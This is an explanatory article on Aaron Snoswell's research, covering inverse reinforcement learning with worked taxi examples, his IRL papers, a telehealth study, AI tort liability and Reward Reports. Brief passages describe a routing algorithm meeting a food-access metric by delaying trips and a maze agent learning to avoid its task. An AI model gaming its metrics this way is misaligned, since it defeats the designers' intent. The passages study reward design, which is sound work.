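# Aaron J. Snoswell: career and research, from inverse reinforcement learning to AI accountability

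## Engineering training and the problem he took up

Aaron J. Snoswell is an Australian computer scientist who studies the social effects of generative AI and how people can hold automated systems to account. He is a senior research fellow at the Generative AI Lab in the School of Communication at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He trained in engineering before completing a doctorate on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring someone's goals from their actions.

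### Degree, industry and doctorate

Snoswell's first degree was in mechatronic engineering, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics, control and software. His QUT staff page, *Dr Aaron Snoswell*, lists a Bachelor of Engineering with first-class honours from the University of Queensland. Before entering academia, he worked as an engineer in medical device research and development, pilot and astronaut training, robotics, and software. Both the QUT page and *Aaron Snoswell*, his profile at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), list these fields. He is an associate investigator at the centre.

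He returned to the University of Queensland for his doctorate. MINT Lab, a research group on the philosophy of AI that lists him as an affiliate, says in its profile *Aaron Snoswell* that he took the degree jointly in the School of Mathematics and Physics and the School of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering. The combination suited IRL, which has a robotics side, since its usual purpose is to get a machine to act well, and a statistical side, since it infers something hidden from a limited set of recordings.

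His advisers were Nan Ye and Surya Singh, and he worked in the university's Robotics Design Lab. Ye is a statistician and data scientist in the School of Mathematics and Physics. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the National University of Singapore and held postdoctoral positions there, at QUT and at the University of California, Berkeley. Singh had moved to Intuitive Surgical, a maker of surgical robots, by June 2021, but he remained a co-author on the doctoral papers. In a student profile at ACEMS, a national centre for mathematics and statistics, Snoswell described his topic as efficient algorithms for "multi-modal" IRL. Here the term refers to recordings that mix several modes of behaviour, such as those of drivers with different aims, and not to images or sound.

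Snoswell was also a Global Change Scholar. The University of Queensland's *Global Change Scholars Program*, which ran from 2017 to 2025, gave 204 doctoral students from across the faculties twelve months of training in interdisciplinary research. Scholars applied their skills to problems outside their own fields, some drawn from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Snoswell also taught on undergraduate and postgraduate courses, including advanced statistics, mathematics, pattern recognition, machine learning, robotics and control theory. The university awarded him a doctorate in 2022 for his thesis, *Modelling and explaining behaviour with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

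### A taxi and its reward

Taxis appear often in Snoswell's doctoral work, and a single taxi trip can explain the ideas behind it. Suppose a driver picks up a passenger at a railway station and has to reach a hospital. The road through town is 8 kilometres long and takes 25 minutes, while the motorway is 14 kilometres and takes 15 minutes.

The standard way to write down such a task is as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, the junctions where the taxi might be), actions (the turns open to the driver at each one), the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. It uses probabilities because actions can go wrong. For example, a driver who heads for the bridge may find a lorry blocking it one day in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the taxi got there. The model also includes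 a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

The reward function gives each state or action a number, which determines what counts as a good trip. In their papers, Snoswell, Singh and Ye build it as a weighted sum of measurable features. For the taxi, these could be kilometres and minutes. Ignoring discounting, a trip's total reward is then minus *a* times its length, minus *b* times its duration, where *a* and *b* are the penalties per kilometre and per minute. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

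Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to find such a policy. A learner with no map would drive both roads many times, keep a running score for each, and drift towards the road with the better score. Which road that is depends entirely on the reward function:

| Reward function | Through town | Motorway | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per kilometre | −8 | −14 | Town |
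| −1 per minute | −25 | −15 | Motorway |
| −10 per minute | −250 | −150 | Motorway |
| −1 per kilometre and −1 per minute | −33 | −29 | Motorway |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | Either |

### From the route back to the aim

Suppose an observer has the taxi's GPS trace, from station to motorway to hospital, but doesn't know the reward function. The trace is a demonstration, a recorded sequence of states and actions. Inferring a reward function from a set of demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) sets out a version in which the observer knows everything about the Markov decision process (MDP) except the reward weights. The observer tries to find weights that make the demonstrations look optimal by some criterion, such as the highest discounted total reward.

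A driver who took the motorway could have had any of four of the five reward functions in the table. Under the general formula, the motorway is a best choice whenever 14*a* + 15*b* ≤ 8*a* + 25*b*, which simplifies to *a* ≤ (5/3)*b*. So the trip shows only that a kilometre matters to this driver no more than one and two-thirds minutes do.

Suppose the same driver, on another day, chooses a road of 5 kilometres and 12 minutes over one of 9 kilometres and 10 minutes. That choice is optimal only if *a* is at least half of *b*. Together, the two demonstrations put the value of a kilometre between half a minute and one and two-thirds minutes. More trips could narrow the range but could never determine the scale, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every total by ten without changing the order of the routes.

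The bottom row of the table shows a problem with IRL. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to IRL by Jordan Alexander, points out that every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so zero is always a formally correct but useless answer to an IRL problem. Other constants have the same effect in a task that never ends, because a reward of *c* at every step adds up to *c*/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. But a taxi trip ends at the hospital, so a constant penalty at each junction favours the route with fewer junctions, and a constant bonus favours passing through more of them. Snoswell and colleagues cite a result that rescaling a reward by a positive factor and shifting it by a constant leave the optimal policy unchanged. This is always true of rescaling, but it is guaranteed for shifting only when all trips have the same number of steps or go on forever.

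Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its standard formulation in 2000, put the ambiguity in a single inequality. Suppose the number of states is finite and rewards attach to states, so that *R* is simply a list of one reward per state. Let *P*₁ be the table of transition probabilities for the actions the expert takes, and *P*ₐ the table for some alternative action *a*. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

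(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

in every state, where *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the expected discounted total from each state for someone who goes on behaving as the expert does. The bracket in front compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads. In words: departing once from the expert's choice, and then going back to it, never pays.

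The inequality holds when *R* = 0. If some *R* satisfies it, so does 10*R*, and so does the sum of any two solutions. The data therefore fit a cone of reward functions, and the algorithm needs another basis for choosing one. As Alexander explains, Ng and Russell supplied two. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin, and they capped the size of the rewards so that the margin could not grow without limit. They also penalised large rewards, which pushes most entries of the list to zero and leaves a simple explanation. Linear programming, a fast standard technique, then finds the answer. Both preferences are judgements about what a sensible reward function looks like, and are not based on anything the driver did. Ng and Russell themselves allowed that other rules might serve as well.

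How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Someone who only wants a machine to drive these same roads as well as this driver doesn't need to resolve it. Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without identifying the weights, by matching the demonstrator's average features. For the taxi, those are the average kilometres and minutes.

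The two earlier demonstrations don't show exactly how much the driver cares about distance relative to time. They fit a driver who values a kilometre at a minute and a half, and also one who values it at 36 seconds. If the city opens a tunnel that makes the hospital trip 12 kilometres and 17 minutes, the first driver will switch to it and the second will stay on the motorway. Even matching averages doesn't determine a single policy, as Snoswell and colleagues note, because many policies can produce the same averages. They started from the maximum entropy approach, which chooses the most non-committal model of behaviour that still matches the averages, and much of the thesis is about getting that approach right.

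Real recordings can also mix trips made with different preferences. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes taxi drivers in Porto who take very different roads between the same two points, because one passenger wants the cheap route and another the quick one. Nobody labels the trips by preference. In the invented example, if a record included both the town road and the motorway, a single reward function would have to value them equally, which requires *a* to be exactly five-thirds of *b* and describes neither passenger. This is the "multi-modal" problem mentioned in the ACEMS profile, and the other main subject of the thesis.

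### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want of them. This is difficult partly because the people who build a system have to state its goal, and most human goals are hard to write down. Alexander gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designers could list the things a good driver does, such as stopping at red lights, staying off the pavement and avoiding pedestrians. But the list would have to cover every behaviour of interest, and each item would need a weight, so someone would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offered a way round this by having an algorithm infer the weights from recordings of people driving.

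Ng and Russell wanted to recover the reward function rather than copy the behaviour because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy covers the situations in the recordings, whereas a reward function can in principle guide a machine through situations the demonstrator never met. This is useful for alignment because nobody can demonstrate good conduct in every circumstance a capable machine will face. Yet this use of IRL is also the most exposed to the ambiguity, as the tunnel example shows, because the reward has to be right in situations where no demonstration is available to check it.

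A second weakness is that any IRL algorithm needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and the real relationship is too complex for a simple model to capture in full. An Oxford thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, distinguishes this problem from the ambiguity of rewards. For example, a driver may take the motorway every day out of habit, or because nobody ever mentioned the road through town. An algorithm that assumes optimal choice will interpret this as a preference for speed, and more recordings of the same habit will only strengthen the mistake. Ng and Russell had already listed imperfect demonstrators among the problems for later work.

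Snoswell's stated motive at the time was closer to engineering. *Maximum Entropy Approaches for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a talk abstract by Snoswell, Singh and Ye, starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand for an autonomous agent and proposes learning from experts instead. Their test data came from taxi trips. He later applied the method to people's personal preferences, and the University of Queensland's *Dr Nan Ye* page lists a 2024 article by Snoswell, Centaine Snoswell and Ye on using IRL to elicit what patients prefer. The MINT Lab profile, which dates from his time as a research fellow in computational law, mentions alignment by name and describes his interest in how legal and technical mechanisms together might make AI systems both aligned and accountable.

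## The doctoral research on inverse reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2022

In July 2019 Snoswell, Singh and Ye gave a conference talk in Brisbane on maximum entropy IRL. It is the earliest of their joint works listed on Ye's University of Queensland page. In the abstract, they announced a new derivation of the model and tests on taxi trips. Their paper on both came out in December 2020, and a second paper, on demonstrations with mixed aims, followed in June 2021. The subtitle of the 2022 thesis, *Maximum Entropy and Multiple Intent methods*, refers to the subjects of both papers.

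### The maximum entropy model

The maximum entropy model doesn't assume that a driver always takes the best route. It gives every possible path a probability:

*p*(path) = *q*(path) · exp(*R*(path)) / *Z*

Here *R* is the path's total reward. The factor *q* accounts for the environment. It is the chance of the starting state multiplied by the chance of each transition given the action taken. *Z* is the sum of *q* · exp(*R*) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

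Suppose the taxi can take only the town road (25 minutes) or the motorway (15 minutes) to the hospital, and nothing can go wrong on either, so *q* is the same for both. With a penalty of 0.1 per minute, the total rewards are −2.5 and −1.5, and the driver takes the motorway on 73% of trips. With a penalty of 0.2, the figure is 88%. The scale of the rewards in this model therefore measures how consistently the driver picks the better road. Perfectly optimal trips could not reveal that scale, however many were observed. The drawback is that the best-fitting penalty grows towards infinity if the driver always takes the motorway.

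Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the model in 2008. They looked for the distribution over paths with the highest entropy (the most evenly spread) among those that match the average features of the demonstrations. This works well when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, maximising entropy over paths gives exp(*R*)/*Z* without the *q*, so a path that depends on a very unlikely event gets the same probability as an ordinary path with the same reward. Adding the transition probabilities then requires a separate argument, which Snoswell and colleagues describe as heuristic.

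They replaced it with a derivation that has *q* in it from the start. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. Their version looks for the *p* closest to the task's own dynamics that still matches the demonstrated features. With φ for a path's features, the problem is to

minimise Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), subject to Σ *p*φ = the demonstrated average and Σ *p* = 1.

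Attaching a multiplier θ to each feature and setting the derivative to zero gives ln(*p*/*q*) = θ·φ + a constant. Taking exponentials gives *p* = *q* · exp(θ·φ)/*Z*, which is the model above, with the multipliers as the reward weights. If all paths have the same *q*, the result is the same as Ziebart's. The derivation also puts the model in the same family as relative entropy IRL, an existing method, and it led the three to a learning algorithm for cases where the transition probabilities are unknown.

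### An error in the standard algorithms

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. At each step, the algorithm compares the average features of the demonstrations with the averages the current weights predict, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. To predict those averages, it has to compute how likely a path is to visit each state. If these probabilities are wrong, the algorithm arrives at the wrong weights even when the data is good.

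Ziebart published procedures for computing them in 2008 and 2010. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the procedures give only approximate answers, and found the same fault in existing software. One of their illustrations is a chain of four states, each leading only to the next, in which a path may end at any point. With invented rewards of 0, 0, 0 and ln 2 for the four states, and no discounting, the possible paths are:

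| Path | Total reward | Weight, exp(*R*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | ln 2 | 2 | 2/5 |

The weights add up to *Z* = 5, so a path reaches the last state with probability 2/5. A calculation that included only which way to go from each state, and ignored the chance of stopping, would wrongly give a probability of 1.

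The number of paths through a city grows exponentially with length, so there are too many to list, and the exact method sums their weights in two sweeps. A forward sweep adds up the weights of all the ways of reaching a state after a given number of steps, and a backward sweep does the same for all the ways of continuing from there. Multiplying the two sums and dividing by *Z* gives the visit probability. The third state in the chain can be reached in one way, with weight 1. From there a path can stop, with weight 1, or go on, with weight 2, so the visit probability is 1 × (1 + 2) / 5 = 3/5, as in the table.

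Demonstrations differ in length, and the basic version of the method must account for every length up to the longest, *L*, so its running time grows with *L*². A faster version adds a dummy state with no reward, where each finished path stays until step *L*. All paths then have the same length, and the running time grows in proportion to *L*.

The team measured the effect on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Because the true reward is known, they could compute the inverse learning error, the value an agent loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations and 50 repeats, the exact algorithm had an error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for Ziebart's 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 one. All three fitted the same kind of model, so most of the older algorithms' error in this game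 came from how they did the calculation.

Their larger test used taxi journeys from Porto, recorded in 2013 and 2014. The team modelled the road map as a Markov decision process (MDP) with 292,604 road segments as its states, then trained on 13,551 paths and tested on 5,808. Because the drivers' true rewards are unknown, the test measured how well the method forecast routes. It showed that exact computation is feasible for a whole city. But it provides little evidence about the new derivation, because a turn on this map always leads to the intended road, and the old and new derivations agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

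### Several intents in one dataset

In 2021, Snoswell and colleagues proposed LiMIIRL (Lightweight Multiple-Intent Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for records that mix passengers' aims, as Porto's do. It builds on the usual method, expectation maximisation (EM), which starts with a guess at the reward functions and how common each one is. EM first computes the probability that each trip came from each reward function. For example, if two intents are equally common, and a trip has probability 0.3 under the "quick" reward and 0.1 under the "cheap" one, the trip counts as 75% quick. EM then refits each reward function to the trips, weighted by these percentages, and repeats both steps.

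Each round of EM improves the fit, but the result depends on the initial guesses. If these are random, both rewards may start with a mixture of quick and cheap trips. Refitting turns each mixture into a compromise reward, which is then assigned the same mixture in the next round. EM can settle at this local optimum, where no small change improves the fit.

LiMIIRL uses a standard clustering algorithm to group the trips by their features, such as kilometres on each type of road, before EM begins. Each group supplies one initial reward function, either by fitting a reward to the group with ordinary IRL or, more simply, by using the group's average features directly as the weights. The simpler method makes sense when the groups are well separated, because weights that point towards one group's average then score that group's trips highly and the others' poorly.

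The paper proves that this simpler starting point is closer to one that EM would leave unchanged when the groups are further apart and the clustering misplaces fewer trips. This doesn't guarantee that the method finds the right rewards, because EM would also leave a bad local optimum unchanged, so that has to be tested by experiment.

The team needed to score a whole set of learned rewards against the true set, which could differ in number and in shares. Their metric, generalised expected value difference (GEVD), splits and pairs the two sets in the way that loses the least value, and a perfect match scores 0. For example, say 60% of passengers want the quick route and 40% the short one, and an algorithm learns both rewards correctly but estimates the shares at 50% each. In the best pairing, 10% of passengers want the quick route but get the short one. If each of them loses ten minutes, the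 score is 0.1 × 10, or one minute.

They tested the method on ElementWorld, a grid they designed themselves. An agent crosses from bottom to top over lanes of different elements, such as water, dirt and grass, and has one of three intents, each preferring a different element. Every run had 100 demonstrations, and these are averages over 100 randomly generated grids:

| Start | EM rounds | Seconds | Clustering error | Reward error (GEVD) |
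|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.41 | 33.20 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.08 | 21.86 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.22 | 136.58 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

With fitted rewards, LiMIIRL did about as well as a learner that had the true labels. The paper's text gives the cut in clustering error as 90%, but a fall from 0.13 to 0.03 is a 77% cut. Models trained from random starts gave test demonstrations almost the same probability as the others did, even though their rewards were clearly worse, so checking only the models' fit would not have revealed the problem.

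On the Porto data, the fuller start again saved time. EM finished in an average of 1.17 rounds and about 68 minutes, compared with 3.33 rounds and 198 minutes from random starts. The simpler start gave no speed-up, averaging 4.17 rounds and 243 minutes. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to the data, which substantially violate the assumption of separate clusters. Real journeys overlap, so a group's average features don't distinguish its trips from others.

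A preliminary clustering suggested about three intents. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits, while the remaining reward functions favoured other districts or types of road. These are plausible driving styles, but the records have no labels, so neither the clustering error nor GEVD could confirm them. All the starting methods led to about equally accurate forecasts of the test trips.

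### Patients and appointments

After his doctorate, Snoswell applied the exact algorithm to hospital patients. In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) studied an immunology clinic at the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane that held some consultations by video. They examined which kind of consultation patients preferred and whether video changed how often patients missed appointments.

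The scheduling records ran from October 2015 to September 2018. After excluding cases that began before then, the researchers had 1,026 courses of care, half of them with no more than two appointments. Their model has five states: the patient has an upcoming in-person appointment, has an upcoming video appointment, or has left the clinic through discharge, hospital admission or removal from the list. The patient either attends or misses each appointment. Clinic experts estimated the probabilities of moving between states, including a 55% chance of leaving the service after a missed appointment and 15% after an attended one.

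The algorithm gave each state a reward between −1 and 1. Across all patients, it gave video appointments −0.71 and in-person appointments −0.76, a small but statistically significant preference for video. Patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person appointments by 0.23, and those under 30 preferred them by 0.07. First Nations patients preferred video by 0.23. Private patients had the largest gap, 0.71 in favour of video, but there were only eight of them.

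The paper doesn't report how accurately the model predicts individual attendance. The formula for its "odds ratios" divides one probability by another. The ratio for video compared with in-person appointments is 1.02, so the model predicts that patients are slightly more likely to miss video appointments. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the results agree with evidence that telehealth can reduce non-attendance. An earlier logistic regression on the same data had found fewer missed appointments by video, and much larger effects for patient characteristics.

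Snoswell and colleagues suggest that effects shrink once a model treats patients as planning over a series of visits. The reward function could also explain the small effect. It assigns rewards only to the five states, so an appointment is worth the same whether or not the patient attends, and missing one matters only through what the clinic does next. The model therefore can't represent video making attendance easier, so the ratio of 1.02 is weak evidence about how video affects attendance.

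### The dependence on a model of choice

The main objection to IRL as a way of learning people's values is that the inferred reward may be wrong if the assumed model of choice is wrong. Joar Skalse raises this objection in the Oxford thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*.

In the clinic study, for example, the experts estimated that 65% of patients who leave after attending are discharged and that the rest are admitted to hospital. The fitted rewards are 0.95 for discharge and −0.63 for admission. Under the maximum entropy formula, these rewards change the probabilities of outcomes as well as of choices, which raises the 65% to about 90%. But patients can't choose to be discharged. If the clinic discharged more people than the experts had estimated, the algorithm would record the difference as a preference. Patients no doubt prefer going home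 to being admitted, but the fitted rewards don't measure how strongly.

Snoswell's doctoral methods deal with other sources of error. The exact algorithm removes mistakes in computing the model's predictions, and LiMIIRL drops the assumption that everyone in a dataset wants the same thing. Neither method tests whether people choose in the way the formula assumes. If they don't, the exact algorithm still gives a wrong answer, though a more precise one, and LiMIIRL could classify drivers who have never heard of the town road as a separate group that prefers motorways. The clinic paper acknowledges that its behavioural model, like the alternatives, relies on assumptions.

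How much this matters depends on the use. A forecast of taxi routes can be checked against new trips, and it may be accurate even if the model is wrong about the drivers' motives, but a claim about what someone values can't be checked this way. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out mathematically exactly which errors each standard behavioural model can tolerate. Researchers can use these results to identify which mistakes would be harmless, but they still need evidence about how people choose to find out which mistakes a model of real people contains.

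In recent work, researchers still use IRL both to describe behaviour and to train machines. In robotics, they have applied multiple-intent IRL to a large collection of unlabelled manipulation recordings and recovered intentions that people could recognise and name. Snoswell's next work on rewards was about systems whose builders can state the goal themselves, in documents called Reward Reports.

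## Accountability research at ADM+S, 2022 and 2023

By May 2022, Snoswell had joined QUT as a postdoctoral research fellow in computational law and AI accountability, based at ADM+S. His research moved from algorithms that infer goals to the legal question of who is responsible when an automated system causes harm, and how that can be proved. He worked on this question with Henry Fraser, a research fellow in law, accountability and data science, and Rhyle Simcock, a doctoral candidate. Their work was part of a QUT project on public interest litigation over automated decisions. The project team set out to interview class action lawyers, pro bono lawyers and others about what helps or hinders such lawsuits.

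### Proving fault in an opaque system

Fraser, Snoswell and Simcock presented "AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation" at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in Seoul in June 2022. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. As Dela Cruz (2022) explains in *ACM FAccT 2022*, the three stressed that an explanation of an AI system should address the specific set of facts a claimant has to prove (the cause of action). The paper covers misleading conduct, negligence, and product liability for safety defects.

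A public article from the month before, by Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), *When self-driving cars crash, who’s responsible?*, starts from an accident in Australia that March. A Tesla Model 3, reportedly on autopilot, hit a pedestrian and caused life-threatening injuries. Suppose the victim of a similar crash sues the manufacturer under Australian law. In outline, she could bring any of these claims:

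| Claim | What she must prove | Technical evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The manufacturer took less care than it reasonably should have, and this caused her injury | Test records, and an explanation of why the car didn't brake |
| Safety defect | The car was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect | Tests of how often it misses pedestrians in similar conditions |
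| Misleading conduct | Statements about autopilot were misleading, and she was hurt as a result | A comparison of what the company promised with what the car does |

In negligence, the unpredictability of a neural network doesn't excuse its manufacturer. Snoswell and colleagues compare the problem with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a woman who found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. They read the case as faulting the manufacturer for an unsafe bottling process, without requiring him to have predicted how snails would behave. By the same logic, the pedestrian has to show that Tesla's testing, audits or monitoring fell short, but not that Tesla could have foreseen this particular decision by the car.

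Laws differ in how much care they require. Australian negligence law accepts weaker precautions when a risk is unlikely or mild, or when stronger precautions would reduce the overall benefit of a risky activity. The European Union's draft AI regulation, as it stood in 2022, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", however burdensome this was.

Opacity causes the most trouble when the pedestrian tries to prove what went wrong and why. If the car never braked, the cameras may have missed her, the network may have classified her as a shadow, or it may have recognised her and predicted that she would stop at the kerb. The car's logs might show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. But autopilot relies on deep neural networks, and even their developers can't be sure why a network produced a given output. Without an explanation, she can't connect the crash to a precaution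 that Tesla failed to take.

One family of techniques tests the network on altered copies of the same image. Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian a score of 0.3, and the car brakes only above 0.5. An expert covers one patch of the image at a time. Covering most patches makes no difference, but covering the glare from a headlight raises the score to 0.8. This is good evidence that glare caused the failure, but it doesn't establish negligence, because a careful manufacturer might have missed the problem too. The pedestrian also needs to know whether Tesla tested for glare, what it found, and how hard the fault would have been to fix.

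These techniques can also mislead. Covering part of an image produces a picture that a camera on a road would not record, so the result may depend on whether the expert fills the patch with grey, black or a blur. Snoswell and colleagues illustrate explainable AI with a classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created that example, had deliberately trained the classifier on wolves in snow, so they knew the right explanation in advance. Opposing experts in a lawsuit would not know the right explanation, and different methods can give them different explanations of the same decision.

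The three found some encouragement in a consumer case against the hotel booking company Trivago. The competition regulator, the ACCC, had sued Trivago for misleading customers about room rates, and in April 2022 the Federal Court of Australia penalised the company A$44.7 million. A critical question was how Trivago's ranking algorithm chose the offer at the top of the list. The court set disclosure rules that protected the company's intellectual property, and both sides called expert witnesses. The ACCC's expert didn't have full access to the system, but could still show that its behaviour was inconsistent with the promise of the "best price".

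The crash victim would find it harder than the ACCC to prove a case. If cheaper offers regularly appear further down the list, the promise of the best price is false, whatever caused the algorithm to rank them that way. A negligence claim depends much more on what caused the algorithm's output. The ACCC is also a national regulator that can pay for experts, and Snoswell and colleagues expected this kind of evidence to be expensive. They suggested that regulators could reduce the difficulty by requiring AI companies to document their systems adequately.

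Later research gives more reason for concern about access. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a catch-22 in which a company doesn't have to open its system until a claimant justifies her request for evidence, which she can't do without knowing what is inside. They found that courts had declined to order disclosure of source code in 21 of 24 contested proceedings over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence.

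They also show why a description of a system may be a poor substitute for the system. Experts who audited the code of FST, another DNA program, found that it excluded weakly informative parts of the sample. The documentation hadn't revealed this choice, which later proved to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. These disputes concerned forensic evidence in American courts, so the count is weak evidence of how an Australian judge would treat a crash victim.

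Like Snoswell and his co-authors, Cen and colleagues use the cause of action to work out what evidence a claimant needs. They identify seven forms of access (to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure) and add that one can often replace another. The pedestrian might not need the car's source code, for example, if her expert could run thousands of altered crash images through the same software. That would require Tesla to have kept that version, and Cen and colleagues point out that companies update and retire models. They also propose a three-part test, drawing on relevance, proportionality and necessity, that judges could apply to disputed requests before trial.

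### Sociotechnical specification

Autonomous vehicles can also do harm without crashing, and a lawsuit over one injury will not reveal that harm. Snoswell studied these wider effects in a 2022 paper with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Michael Dennis, Rowan McAllister and Cathy Wu. Gilbert, who designed his own doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology at Berkeley, was then at Cornell Tech and had moved to the New York Academy of Sciences by late 2023.

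They call this task sociotechnical specification. In his summary of the paper, Gilbert (2022), *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines it as deliberating about the design of vehicle fleets in light of the political and economic context of their deployment. Designers sort open problems by how much people agree about them. A technical problem only needs someone to implement a solution. A sociotechnical problem needs further justification before designers try to control it, and a social problem has no agreed definition yet. The direct effect of cars on air quality is fairly easy to turn into a metric, while the effects of mining cobalt for their batteries raise political and legal questions about supply chains.

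Traffic volume is an example of an effect that no single car's objective captures. Gilbert notes that autonomous vehicles, even electric ones, could worsen greenhouse gas emissions by making traffic so efficient that the roads could hold twice as many cars. If emissions per trip fell by 30% while the number of trips doubled, total emissions would rise by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), even though every car had met its own target. Someone has to look at the whole fleet to see this problem and decide whether the extra trips are worth it.

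Gilbert's dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), contains an earlier version of the idea, with a worked metric for access to food. Let *t*(*h*, *f*) be the travel time from home *h* to food shop *f* under a given routing algorithm. A home passes if

min *t*(*h*, good *f*) − min *t*(*h*, bad *f*) < *c*,

where *c* is the extra time people will accept to reach better food. A designer can then score a routing algorithm by the share of homes that pass.

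Suppose *c* is 10 minutes, and four homes face extra journeys of 5, 8, 15 and 20 minutes. Two of the four pass. A new route that shortens the third home's trip to good food by seven minutes raises the score to three out of four. But the algorithm could also make the third home pass by delaying its trip to the nearest takeaway by seven minutes, without getting anyone to a greengrocer faster. Gilbert recognised that a system might do this, and that people might find it paternalistic. His answer was to adapt the design to the people it affects, since he thought even a crude metric was better than ignoring the effect.

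This leaves open who should choose the metric. Gilbert opposes letting private companies dictate public policy through their routing software. He thinks autonomous vehicles will probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials, but he doesn't say how companies and governments would coordinate their commitments.

### Reward Reports

After choosing a metric, a designer still needs to record the reasons and check later whether it had the intended effect. Reward Reports are meant for this. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper by Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, introduced them in February 2022. Snoswell then joined the four as a co-author of the research paper on Reward Reports, which first came out in April 2022 and appeared at the AI ethics conference AIES in 2023.

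Lambert trained in robotics, then built language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. He now has a non-profit, Trillium Labs, which works on post-training, the later stages of training that make a language model useful (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*).

The proposal rests on a distinction between three kinds of feedback, which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, explain with a chatbot:

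- **Control feedback** runs from the current state to the next action. The chatbot reads the conversation so far and chooses the next words. Its replies change as the conversation does, but the rule for producing them stays the same.
- **Behaviour feedback** changes the rule itself. If the developer collects users' ratings and retrains the model on them, today's conversations influence how it answers next month.
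- **Exogenous feedback** passes through the world outside the system's specification. The chatbot may change how people search the web or write, and so change the conversations and texts that later versions learn from.

Designers can include the first two in the formal model of the task, but they may not know in advance where to look for the third. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022), a post for a robotics audience, gives the example of a news recommender designed to get clicks. Editors respond by writing more sensational headlines, so the supply of articles changes even though the designer treated it as fixed. The team's remedy is to document how the system and its surroundings change over time.

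The same post describes design choices that can create such risks. A car that plans only as far as staying in its lane will behave differently from one that plans a route across the city, even if both minimise travel time. A car whose sensors cover only the road surface can't take pedestrians into account. An agent in a maze might learn to avoid the task altogether if its reward puts too much weight on time. Designers make these choices before training, so tests of the finished model may not reveal the reasons for them.

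A Reward Report has six parts. For a chatbot, the designers might have to answer questions like these:

| Part | Example question |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the chatbot, and since when? |
| Optimisation intent | What does the reward favour, and which known failures might it encourage? |
| Institutional interface | Who else has a stake in the chatbot, and how can a user contest what it does? |
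| Implementation | How did the designers build the reward, and how often do they retrain the model? |
| Evaluation | How far do tests before release predict behaviour with real users? |
| System maintenance | When will the designers revise the report, and what would make them do it sooner? |

The last part also contains a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the key difference from other machine learning documentation. The best-known alternative is the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended uses and measured performance. They argue that issuing a new card with every version wouldn't be enough, because a card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would change their minds. The interface may also look the same to users after the model behind it has changed.

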